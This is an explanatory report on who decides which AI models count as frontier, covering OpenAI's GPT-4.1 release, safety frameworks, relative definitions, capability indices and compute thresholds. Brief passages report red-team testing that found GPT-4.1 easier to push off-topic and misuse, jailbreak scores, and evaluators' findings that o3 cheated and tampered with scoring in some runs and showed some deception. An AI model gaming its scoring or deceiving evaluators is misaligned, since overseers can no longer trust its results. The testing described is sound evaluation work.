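# Who decides which AI models count as frontier in safety commitments and disclosures

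## What it means for a model to count as frontier

A frontier model is, loosely speaking, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Developers train general-purpose models on very broad data, and customers use them for many purposes, from writing software to reviewing contracts. "Frontier" has also become an administrative category. Many AI companies have promised to test their frontier models for severe risks and publish the results, and some laws place duties on the developers of such models. Many of those promises and duties do not apply to models outside the category. The company that made a model usually decides whether it belongs in the category, and that decision is often a matter of judgement.

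### The case of GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025. At first it offered the model only to developers, through its API (the interface other companies' software uses to send requests to a model), and not in ChatGPT (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*). OpenAI did not publish a system card, or model card (a document reporting a model's tests, risks and safeguards), with the release. The company told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". In May its head of safety systems said this was because GPT-4.1 added no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound or images) and did not surpass o3, another OpenAI model.

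When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, it chose to compare the model with GPT-4o, which was older and weaker. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, OpenAI's announcement, said that GPT-4.1 outperformed GPT-4o "across the board" and was "a leading model for coding". The main evidence came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) in which a model must repair faults in real software. GPT-4.1 completed 54.6% of the tasks and GPT-4o 33.2%. OpenAI also announced a record score on a benchmark of long videos.

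The later comparison with o3 is awkward because OpenAI (2025) released o3 on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1. When GPT-4.1 came out, OpenAI could compare it with o3, but the public could not. A customer reading the announcement could not have known that GPT-4.1's frontier status would be decided by comparison with a model not yet released.

Still, the order of the releases doesn't settle the matter against OpenAI, because there is a fair case that GPT-4.1 was behind the frontier from the day it launched, both within OpenAI and across the industry. In the launch tables, two earlier OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, clearly beat GPT-4.1 on a set of hard science questions. Like o3, both reason at length before they answer. The tables contain no other company's models, but The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reportedly reached 70% on the software benchmark.

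It is harder to find the rule that OpenAI was following. On 15 April, in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised to go on publishing safety findings "with each frontier model release", as it had for GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and two products that act on a user's behalf. Here are the scores that OpenAI gave for those four models and GPT-4.1 at the launch:

| Model | Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | On OpenAI's list of frontier releases |
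|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 33.2% | 46.0% | Yes |
| o1 | 41.0% | 75.7% | Yes |
| o3-mini | 49.3% | 77.2% | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 38.0% | 69.5% | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 66.3% | No |

GPT-4o was already old when GPT-4.1 launched, so beating it proves little. GPT-4.5, however, was only 46 days old. In the GPT-4.1 launch post, OpenAI said it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API because GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" at a much lower price. OpenAI was therefore replacing a model on its frontier list with one it did not regard as frontier.

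### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Without published safety results, outsiders ran their own tests. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* described tests by SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. SplxAI had earlier written instructions that turned GPT-4o into a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules. It gave the same instructions to GPT-4.1 and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times more likely than GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse.

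The test somewhat favours the older model, because SplxAI had written the instructions for that model. New instructions that followed OpenAI's advice for GPT-4.1 gave better results, but the researchers needed four to five hours to get them right. Many businesses will reuse their existing instructions, so the original result is the relevant one for them. Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at SplxAI, told CyberScoop that OpenAI's distinction between frontier and fine-tuned models (existing models adapted by further training) made little sense to him in this case, because OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as a kind of successor to GPT-4o.

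Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made the narrower complaint that OpenAI should have been clearer about backing away from an earlier commitment to test fine-tuned models. He granted that people could disagree about whether those models need testing.

When CyberScoop asked OpenAI to clarify its policy, a spokesperson pointed to the new Preparedness Framework and a 2023 post. The framework concentrates on deployments that have "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. In the 2023 post, the company gave priority in safety testing only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". Together with the May statement, these texts contain three different tests. The 2023 wording requires OpenAI to compare a new model with the best from any company. In May, OpenAI made the comparison with its own o3. The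 framework requires a comparison only with a level of dangerous ability.

GPT-4.1 probably falls short on all three tests, so OpenAI could switch between them without contradicting itself. Even o3, the stronger model overall, stayed below OpenAI's thresholds for dangerous ability. But the tests can give different results for other models. If a model outperforms everything its developer has made but trails a competitor's model, it counts as frontier by the in-house comparison but not by the industry one.

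OpenAI published some safety results for GPT-4.1 on 14 May 2025, a month after developers got access to the model. That day it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of safety scores for its models. OpenAI wrote in its release notes that GPT-4.1 had gone through "standard safety evaluations" and referred readers to the Hub for details. VentureBeat reported the scores, where 1 is the best possible. GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 on standard harmful requests and 0.96 on jailbreaks collected from human testers, which are prompts that trick a model into answering what it should refuse. It scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak benchmark on which OpenAI had given o3 a score of 0.97 in April. The two scores may come from different versions of the test, though VentureBeat also reported that GPT-4.1 did worse than o3 on it.

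The Hub is a partial substitute for a system card. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* noted that OpenAI runs the tests itself and chooses which results to share. OpenAI called the shared results "a subset". The tests Engadget listed cover hallucination (invented facts), harmful content, obedience to instructions and jailbreaks. None of them tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

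Later evidence suggests that GPT-4.1's lower capability did not make it harder to misuse. VentureBeat reported that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, both companies found that reasoning models such as o3 resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were susceptible to misuse. Frontier status, as OpenAI applied it in May, depends mostly on a model's capabilities and is a poor guide to how easily users can misuse the model.

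### Frameworks, thresholds and compute

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does about them. These policies generally use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer commits to strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. This is not easy to judge. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, it wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but was taking a precautionary approach.

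Other developers use similar rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review, reproduces the policy of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. If a G42 model crosses the threshold for biological threats or offensive hacking, the policy requires the company to apply the second of its four levels of safeguards against misuse, along with tighter security.

Training compute, a cruder measure, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some legal definitions use it as a stand-in for capability because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model.

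### What frontier status triggers

Counting as frontier has four kinds of consequence for a model: testing before release, a published report, safeguards, and notice to a government. The treatment of o3 illustrates the first two, and also shows what OpenAI did not publish for GPT-4.1.

In the system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, OpenAI reported that it had tested the models in all three of its risk areas and that its internal safety group had concluded neither reached High. It had also given early versions to outside assessors. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, spent 15 days on the models and found that o3 cheated in roughly 1% of its attempts. In one task, which was to make code run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. Pattern Labs, a security company, gave o3 hacking challenges, and it solved 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones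 and none of the 4 hard ones. Apollo Research tested for deception and found some instances. These findings would matter to a customer deciding whether to give o3 access to its systems.

Reports on frontier models have since become more detailed. For GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 flagship, OpenAI described a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But not every system card is this detailed. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of 100 model cards, found technical categories of information in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

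Safeguards depend on test results. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High level must have adequate protections before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. If a developer decides at the outset that a model is not frontier, it may therefore never run the tests that would show whether the model needs stronger protection.

Developers can notify governments voluntarily, and some laws require them to. OpenAI gave government safety institutes in the United States and Britain early access to o3. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework* has a chapter on model reporting and a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders.

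### Three questions about who decides

Deciding whether a model counts as frontier involves three tasks: defining frontier, applying the definition to the model, and checking or overturning the result. Different parties can be responsible for each.

OpenAI wrote the definition of "frontier" that applied to GPT-4.1, to the extent that there was one. Developers can also rewrite their definitions. *Silent Revision*, a 2026 study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, reproduces a rule that required a developer to reassess a model after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements, but found no counterpart in the later version of the framework. Governments write definitions too. In the United States, under Executive Order 14409, the government sets the level of cyber ability that makes a model a "covered frontier model".

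OpenAI also applied the definition. According to its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Everyone involved answers to OpenAI. The public learned the outcome for GPT-4.1 from a remark to a journalist and learned the reasons a month later. OpenAI had set a precedent in August 2024, when it described an update to GPT-4o in its release notes as "not a new frontier-class model" and admitted that it could not yet say exactly how the update differed.

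Outsiders could do little to check OpenAI's label. SplxAI could buy access to GPT-4.1 and probe its behaviour, but it could not run o3 on 14 April or see the internal tests on which OpenAI relied. Neither SplxAI nor Adler could make OpenAI change the label, but they could criticise it in public. That pressure may have partly prompted the Hub, though OpenAI presented it as part of a wider effort to communicate about safety.

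### Two opposed incentives

Calling a new model state of the art at launch helps a developer attract customers, investors and recruits. But the developer has good reason to describe the same model as ordinary in its safety documents, because frontier status brings weeks of testing, review by outside assessors, publication of awkward findings and perhaps a delay while competitors release their models.

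A developer can accurately call the same model "state of the art" and "not frontier", because the two terms can have different scopes. "State of the art" can refer to one benchmark or one class of model. For example, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's own model page presents GPT-4.1 as the smartest model without a reasoning step. "Not frontier" can refer to all models and all abilities together. A reader who sees only one of these descriptions will still misjudge where the model stands.

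None of this shows that OpenAI acted in bad faith over GPT-4.1. Fully testing and reporting on every update would use up testers' time on models that add little danger, and in April 2025 testing o3 was a better use of that time. Developers also don't always benefit from playing down a model's capabilities in safety documents, since a serious warning about those capabilities can also advertise them. But in a borderline case, a developer can benefit from calling the model advanced in its marketing and not frontier in its safety documents, and under a voluntary framework it usually writes both descriptions.

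## Definitions that compare a model with its rivals

Several commitments and proposals define a frontier model by comparing it with other models. Their wording is similar, but they can classify the same model differently because none of them specifies all four things a comparison needs: the rival models, the tests, the margin and the date. Other definitions use dangerous abilities or training compute instead. In *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) sorted the competing definitions and found no single agreed one.

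### The wordings

In July 2023 the US government published voluntary commitments by several AI companies. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applied the commitments about particular models only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". That frontier included GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. CNAS (2023), a US think tank, pointed out that the commitments therefore left out any new model that was only as capable as GPT-4, and apparently narrower systems too.

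A second round of commitments in September used a different comparison. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covered models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model" that the company itself had "produced". A company far behind the industry would still have to test each new model that was its best so far. But the model used for comparison need not be public, so a company with a strong unreleased model could leave out a weaker one that it was about to sell. OpenAI made the same kind of comparison when it explained its treatment of GPT-4.1 by saying that the model did not surpass o3.

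Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted four later signatories. The text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers highly capable general-purpose models or systems (models together with the tools and software around them) that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a model that only equals the most advanced ones qualifies. The UK government used nearly the same definition for its own summit in 2023, but it referred to "today's most advanced models" and gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. The Seoul text omits the examples and the word "today's".

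The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit funded by its member companies, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The evidence can come from "a range of conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments". The Forum uses this definition for membership and deliberately made it wider than the current state of the art so that more companies could contribute. According to its *Membership* page, applicants must show that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. A broad definition does little harm when used for membership, but it could matter more if a regulator used it to decide who must run expensive tests.

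In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed that outside auditors examine AI companies' safety claims. Their definition covers general-purpose models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art", judged on "a broad suite of general capability benchmarks". They describe it as similar to the Forum's, and say the main difference is that it includes systems.

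If a single score measured everything, the two definitions would be almost the same. The Forum's definition requires a model to beat the best score among models that were already in wide use a year ago, while the audit proposal requires it to at least equal the best score any model had reached by then. The gaps in the wording matter when there are many benchmarks.

| | July 2023 commitments | Seoul commitments | Forum membership definition | Audit proposal |
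|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result needed | Beat the rivals | Match or beat them | Beat them | Trail by a year at most |
| Rivals | Models released so far | "The most advanced models" | Models widely deployed for 12 months | The state of the art |
| Do unreleased rivals count? | Apparently not | Open | No | Open |
| Tests | Open | Open | Two kinds, no list | One kind, no list |
| Margin | Open | Open | Open | One year, but no way to turn scores into time |
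| Date of the comparison | "Current" | Open | Open | Open |

Whether a model counts as frontier can depend entirely on which rivals it is compared with. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, listed seven frontier models in May 2026, one from each of seven companies. The list included Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4 alongside the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the memo gave no benchmark or margin for inclusion. "The most advanced models" in the Seoul text could mean a list like this, so that a newcomer would only have to match the weakest of the seven. It could also mean the one or two best models in the world, in which case very few newcomers would qualify.

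Restricted access further complicates these comparisons. Sexton also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting their latest models to selected organisations because the models were so good at cyber offence and defence. Such models are arguably not "widely deployed", in which case the Forum's twelve-month period never starts for them. New models are then compared with weaker rivals, so more of them count as frontier. Under the July 2023 wording, however, a company could argue that a restricted model counts as "released", which would raise the threshold and take other companies' new models out of scope.

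The date of the comparison matters most before a model exists. The Seoul signatories promised to assess the risks of frontier models before release and, "as appropriate, before and during training", when there are no final scores to compare. A developer would have to forecast its own model's ability, and perhaps its rivals'. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggested that companies share a model's expected capability level, compute and training dates before training starts. A company could use such a forecast to settle the model's status early, and others could later check the forecast against the result. Belfield accepts that companies may see this information as commercially sensitive.

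The signatories also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a risk threshold. They set no such requirement for the definition of "frontier", although that definition determines which models the thresholds apply to.

### Five benchmarks and two answers

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model, the candidate, meets the Forum's definition. Only one model that has been in wide use for at least a year is strong enough to affect the comparison. The invented scores below give the percentage of tasks each model completed.

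| Test | Kind | Candidate | Year-old leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Performance | 64 | 58 |
| Mathematics | Performance | 82 | 75 |
| Science questions | Performance | 66 | 84 |
| Hacking challenges | High-risk | 38 | 30 |
| Planning biology experiments | High-risk | 41 | 46 |

The candidate fails if "outperforms" means a higher score on every test, but passes by three to two if it means a higher score on most tests. The candidate narrowly fails if the word means a higher average across all five, with 58.2 against 58.6.

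The word "or" can also be read in two ways. The leader averages higher on the three performance benchmarks, 72.3 to 70.7, while the candidate averages higher on the two high-risk assessments, 39.5 to 38.0. One company could decide that success on either kind of test is enough and call the candidate frontier. Another could read "or" as permission to use only one kind, pick the performance benchmarks and conclude that the candidate is not frontier.

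The phrase "a range of" leaves even more room to choose the tests. If any two or more tests count as a range, these five can be combined in 26 ways. By average score, the candidate wins in 12 of them and the leader in 14. The candidate wins in all 11 combinations that omit the science questions, but in only one of the 15 that include them. A company could leave out that benchmark and still truthfully report that it had used a range of tests.

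Real results are often mixed too. GPT-4.1, for example, beat o1 at software repair but lost to it on science questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 would mean that every benchmark ranked the models in the same order. So mostly the same models do well on different benchmarks. But rankings tend to differ more among models of similar strength, which are the ones in borderline cases.

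### How much a year's lag admits

How far a model trails in capability when it is a year behind depends on how fast the leading models are improving. METR measures capability with a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

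If a model trails by L months and the horizon doubles every D months, its horizon is 2^(−L/D) times the leader's. At the new pace, the horizon doubles 3.3 times in twelve months, so it grows about tenfold. A one-year rule would therefore still count a model as frontier if it can handle a task of about two hours when the leader can handle a 20-hour task.

METR (2026) estimated that the length of tasks models can manage doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, a model a year behind the leader could manage tasks about 30% as long. The same twelve-month window now admits models about three times further behind, though nobody has changed the wording. A window of roughly six months would restore the old gap.

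The factor of ten describes the trend fairly reliably. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If that also holds for the 3.6-month figure, the true factor is between eight and thirteen.

Estimates for individual models are much less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, a wider gap than a year of progress at the new pace. The interval was wide partly because the leading models could do nearly all of METR's tasks at the time. Still, a regulator with only this measure would have struggled to show whether a particular model was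 a year behind.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the number of systems a time window covers depends on the pace of progress. They expect a slowdown to leave very few in scope and a speed-up to bring in many. A slowdown might not have that effect, however, because it also gives slower companies time to catch up. The range of ability that counts as frontier narrows when the leaders stall, but it could fill with the slower companies' models.

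### A standard that moves with the field

The main advantage of a relative test is that nobody has to keep rewriting it. GPT-4 was the leading model in July 2023. A rule fixed at its level would by now cover many cheap, ordinary models, and testers would spend their time on abilities they already understand. A relative rule directs them to models that can do things no earlier model could. Brundage and colleagues also prefer it because it concerns what systems can do, whereas computing power and spending are only proxies for that. They concede that proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

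The main drawback of these definitions is that a model does not become less dangerous when its rivals improve. If the best model in the world can guide a novice through a serious cyberattack, it can still do so a year later, when several companies have far stronger models and more people can probably afford to use it. Yet if another company then releases a new model of the same ability, that model falls outside the July 2023 wording, and outside the Seoul wording on its narrow reading. A one-year window only delays this problem.

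Defenders of relative tests can reply that the newcomer adds little risk, because anyone who wanted such help could already get it from the first model, and banks, hospitals and software companies have had a year to prepare. This is a good argument if the first model was freely available, but not if its developer restricted access or added strong safeguards and the second developer did neither. The second model would then be the first to offer the ability without protection, yet it would escape testing.

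A relative test also makes a company's duties depend on when its competitors release their models. Under the July 2023 wording, a developer could take a model out of scope by delaying its release until a rival had released a stronger one. No developer can know, when it begins a year of work on a model, whether that model will count as frontier at release.

Comparisons based on general benchmarks can also miss narrow models. Brundage and colleagues note that a system trained on certain kinds of data could be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on those benchmarks. They suggest that a rule could have several thresholds, one for general ability and others for specific risks, and that meeting any one of them would be sufficient. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) instead includes models at the frontier "in general-purpose or specialized domains".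 That wording covers narrow models, but applying it requires more comparisons because every specialised field has its own rivals and tests.

Relative tests are a sensible way to choose which new models to examine first, but they are a poor reason to stop scrutinizing an existing model, because a competitor's launch doesn't make that model safer.

### Capability indices as a common yardstick

If everyone used the same overall score, an applier could no longer pick the benchmarks. The best-documented candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

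1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, one with a shallow slope and one with a steep slope. As a model's capability goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on the shallow one and from 25% to 72% on the steep one. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known results, so it can compare models that haven't taken the same tests. It then sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

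On such a scale, a one-year rule can be applied simply by checking whether the candidate scores at least as high as the best model available a year ago. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, already uses the index in a similar way. It identifies the best model at the time of each study as the publicly or commercially available one with the highest Epoch score. It also calculates a second frontier, again from Epoch scores, that excludes the most expensive models. So even with an agreed score, someone must still decide which rivals to include in the comparison.

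The choice of index probably matters little for broad rankings. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared Epoch's index with one built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. But two indices can correlate highly over a wide range of models and still rank closely matched models differently. The correlation also cannot reveal a distortion that affects both indices, such as developers training models to do well on benchmarks in general.

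Epoch AI acknowledges several weaknesses in its index. Some of the data come from developers, who may publish only flattering results, so Epoch adds its own tests and results from independent leaderboards. Developers can also optimise for popular benchmarks. Because Epoch fits all the data together, new results for other models can shift a model's score. A model near the threshold could therefore gain or lose frontier status while its own results stayed the same, unless the rule named a dated snapshot of the index.

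Epoch's index gives a 90% credible interval for each model, which helps define "match", but the rule's author must still decide how to treat uncertain cases. If a model counts as matching the leader whenever their intervals overlap, a developer that publishes few results is more likely to count as frontier, because its model will tend to have a wide interval. If the rule instead requires clear proof that the model has caught up, publishing little helps the same developer avoid frontier status.

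A general index can also miss the abilities that worry governments most. Epoch AI's general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so *Domain-specific ECI* adds 34 of them to produce a cyber score. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a cyber score but no general one, so a rule based on the general index could not have classified it.

Governments might also hesitate to use the index because Google DeepMind funded the paper behind it, and some of the company's researchers helped write that paper. Epoch has full rights over the index, but Google would have an interest in any score that determined its legal duties.

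The timing problem is harder to fix. A developer must decide what safety work to do before it releases a model, when outsiders can rarely test it. Epoch includes a model only when it has at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, so the developer would have to run the benchmarks and calculate the model's score itself. Because Epoch publishes its code, others could at least repeat the calculation after release.

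## Definitions based on training compute

Several governments have defined the frontier by training compute, largely because a developer knows how much computing capacity it has set aside for a model before training it, when it cannot yet run benchmarks. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but California's law on frontier developers, *SB 53* (2025), uses the same threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP.

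### Why lawmakers chose compute

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an analysis of these laws, says that besides being known early, compute is easy for a developer to measure, hard to manipulate, and more closely tied to performance than model size or dataset size. The European Commission (2025), which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, adds in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* that compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. The law therefore needs only one threshold, and nobody has to choose benchmarks or rival models to compare against.

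The EU requires a company to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 floating-point operations. If the estimate is below that threshold, the company must keep monitoring its compute use in case the total passes it later.

California and the EU use their compute thresholds differently. In California, the threshold alone decides whether a general-purpose model is a frontier model, which it is if it exceeds 10^26. The EU's underlying test is relative, much like the Seoul wording, and covers models whose capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Passing 10^25 only creates a presumption that a model meets this test. The company can try to rebut it with benchmark results or forecasts, but it keeps its duties while the Commission decides, and it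 cannot rely on existing or planned safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, a power that exists, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, for models that may still pose systemic risks (the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models).

### The formula and an example

For most language models, a simple approximation gives the training compute:

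C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model forward takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to correct the parameters takes about four more.

Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

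6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is well above the EU threshold and at about a third of California's. The Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time, so the calculation should count only the active ones. If this model had a trillion parameters in total and someone put that figure into the formula, the result would be five times too high and the model would wrongly appear to exceed California's threshold.

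The company then uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. This brings the total to 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP, 6% above California's threshold, so the model counts as a frontier model there only if the reinforcement learning compute is included.

Under SB 53, a developer counts the compute from the first training run and adds whatever it later spends on fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" to the model. Reinforcement learning involves both generating attempts and updating the model, and SB 53 has no separate rule for generating attempts. The natural reading includes both. If a model's total were 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP and the developer left out 5 × 10^25 FLOP used to generate attempts, the total would drop to 5.6 × 10^25 and the model would no longer be frontier.

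The formula is less useful for this stage, because the model generates many tokens that never lead to an update. The European Commission also accepts a hardware-based calculation, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one example, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At an assumed 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

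### What counts towards the total

The Commission's general rule, with listed exceptions, is that companies should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". SB 53 covers the subject in one sentence, which leaves most of the harder cases open.

| Use of compute | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
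| The developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded data | No specific rule |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Exempt | No specific rule |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Exempt | No specific rule |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Exempt | No specific rule |
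| Answering users after release | Outside the total | Outside the total |
| Permitted error in the estimate | 30% | None stated |

Synthetic data is training material that a model has written. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the European Commission expects it to count the compute used to generate all 100. Synthetic data that anyone can access is exempt, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. A company could therefore lower its compute total by publishing its synthetic data, though this would also give its competitors access to the data.

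Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, creates a much bigger gap. If the example model is the parent and generates 10 trillion tokens for a student with 20 billion parameters, training the student takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the data takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parent parameter per token. The total that counts is 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly half the EU threshold, because the 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP that went into the parent is exempt. The student may still have gained much of the parent's ability.

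Elsewhere in the guidelines, however, the Commission treats everything a company develops from its own large training run as the same model, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. On that view, the student might share its parent's status. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper on Technology's Legal Edge, the original model's compute counts when deciding whether a smaller variant is general-purpose at all, which has a separate, lower threshold of 10^23. That is hard to reconcile with the exemption. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. In California, a student trained from scratch is arguably a new model rather than a modification of its parent, in which case the parent's compute would not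 count.

Neither total includes compute spent on answering users, although it can make a model much more capable in practice. A company can often improve a reasoning model's results by allowing it more time per question, without adding to the training total. Under the EU rules, running a model counts if the output becomes private training data for a new model, but not if the output goes to a customer.

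The Commission accepts any method that the company judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. This margin matters only for models near the threshold. If a company reports 3.6 × 10^25, the true total would still be at least 2.5 × 10^25, well above the threshold. But a company that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 may have used 1.04 × 10^25, just above it. California's law sets no margin of error, and the example model exceeded that law's threshold by only 6%, a difference that rounding and assumptions could easily erase.

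### How many models the fixed lines will catch

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. At that rate, training runs grow from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about a year and a half.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above each compute threshold. They projected that the total compute used for AI worldwide would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They then assigned 40% of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. To divide this among models of different sizes, they used the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest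 took roughly 90% of training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions, including the share of compute that goes to the largest model.

The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets. The first two columns of figures are running totals, and the last counts only models released that year.

| Year | Above 10^25 by year's end | Above 10^26 by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest so far |
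|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method against model counts from 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside its 90% range. This gives the method only limited support, because they had fitted it to data that included those years and some of the ranges are very wide. For 2023, the range was 13 to 44 models above 10^24 FLOP, and the observed count was 19.

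The forecast for 2025 looks reasonable so far. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 models as of mid-2025, about halfway between the 24 known at the end of 2024 and the 45 forecast for the end of 2025. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models had also passed the threshold. In November 2026 the list still showed the mid-2025 count, so it can't be used to check the forecast for 2026.

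Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above the higher threshold, 10^26, by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its other scenarios for 2027 range from about 10 models to 80. The projection of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts rely on Epoch's database, so they could share its errors. Epoch also counts a base model and its further-trained versions as one model, so a law that treated each version separately would cover more.

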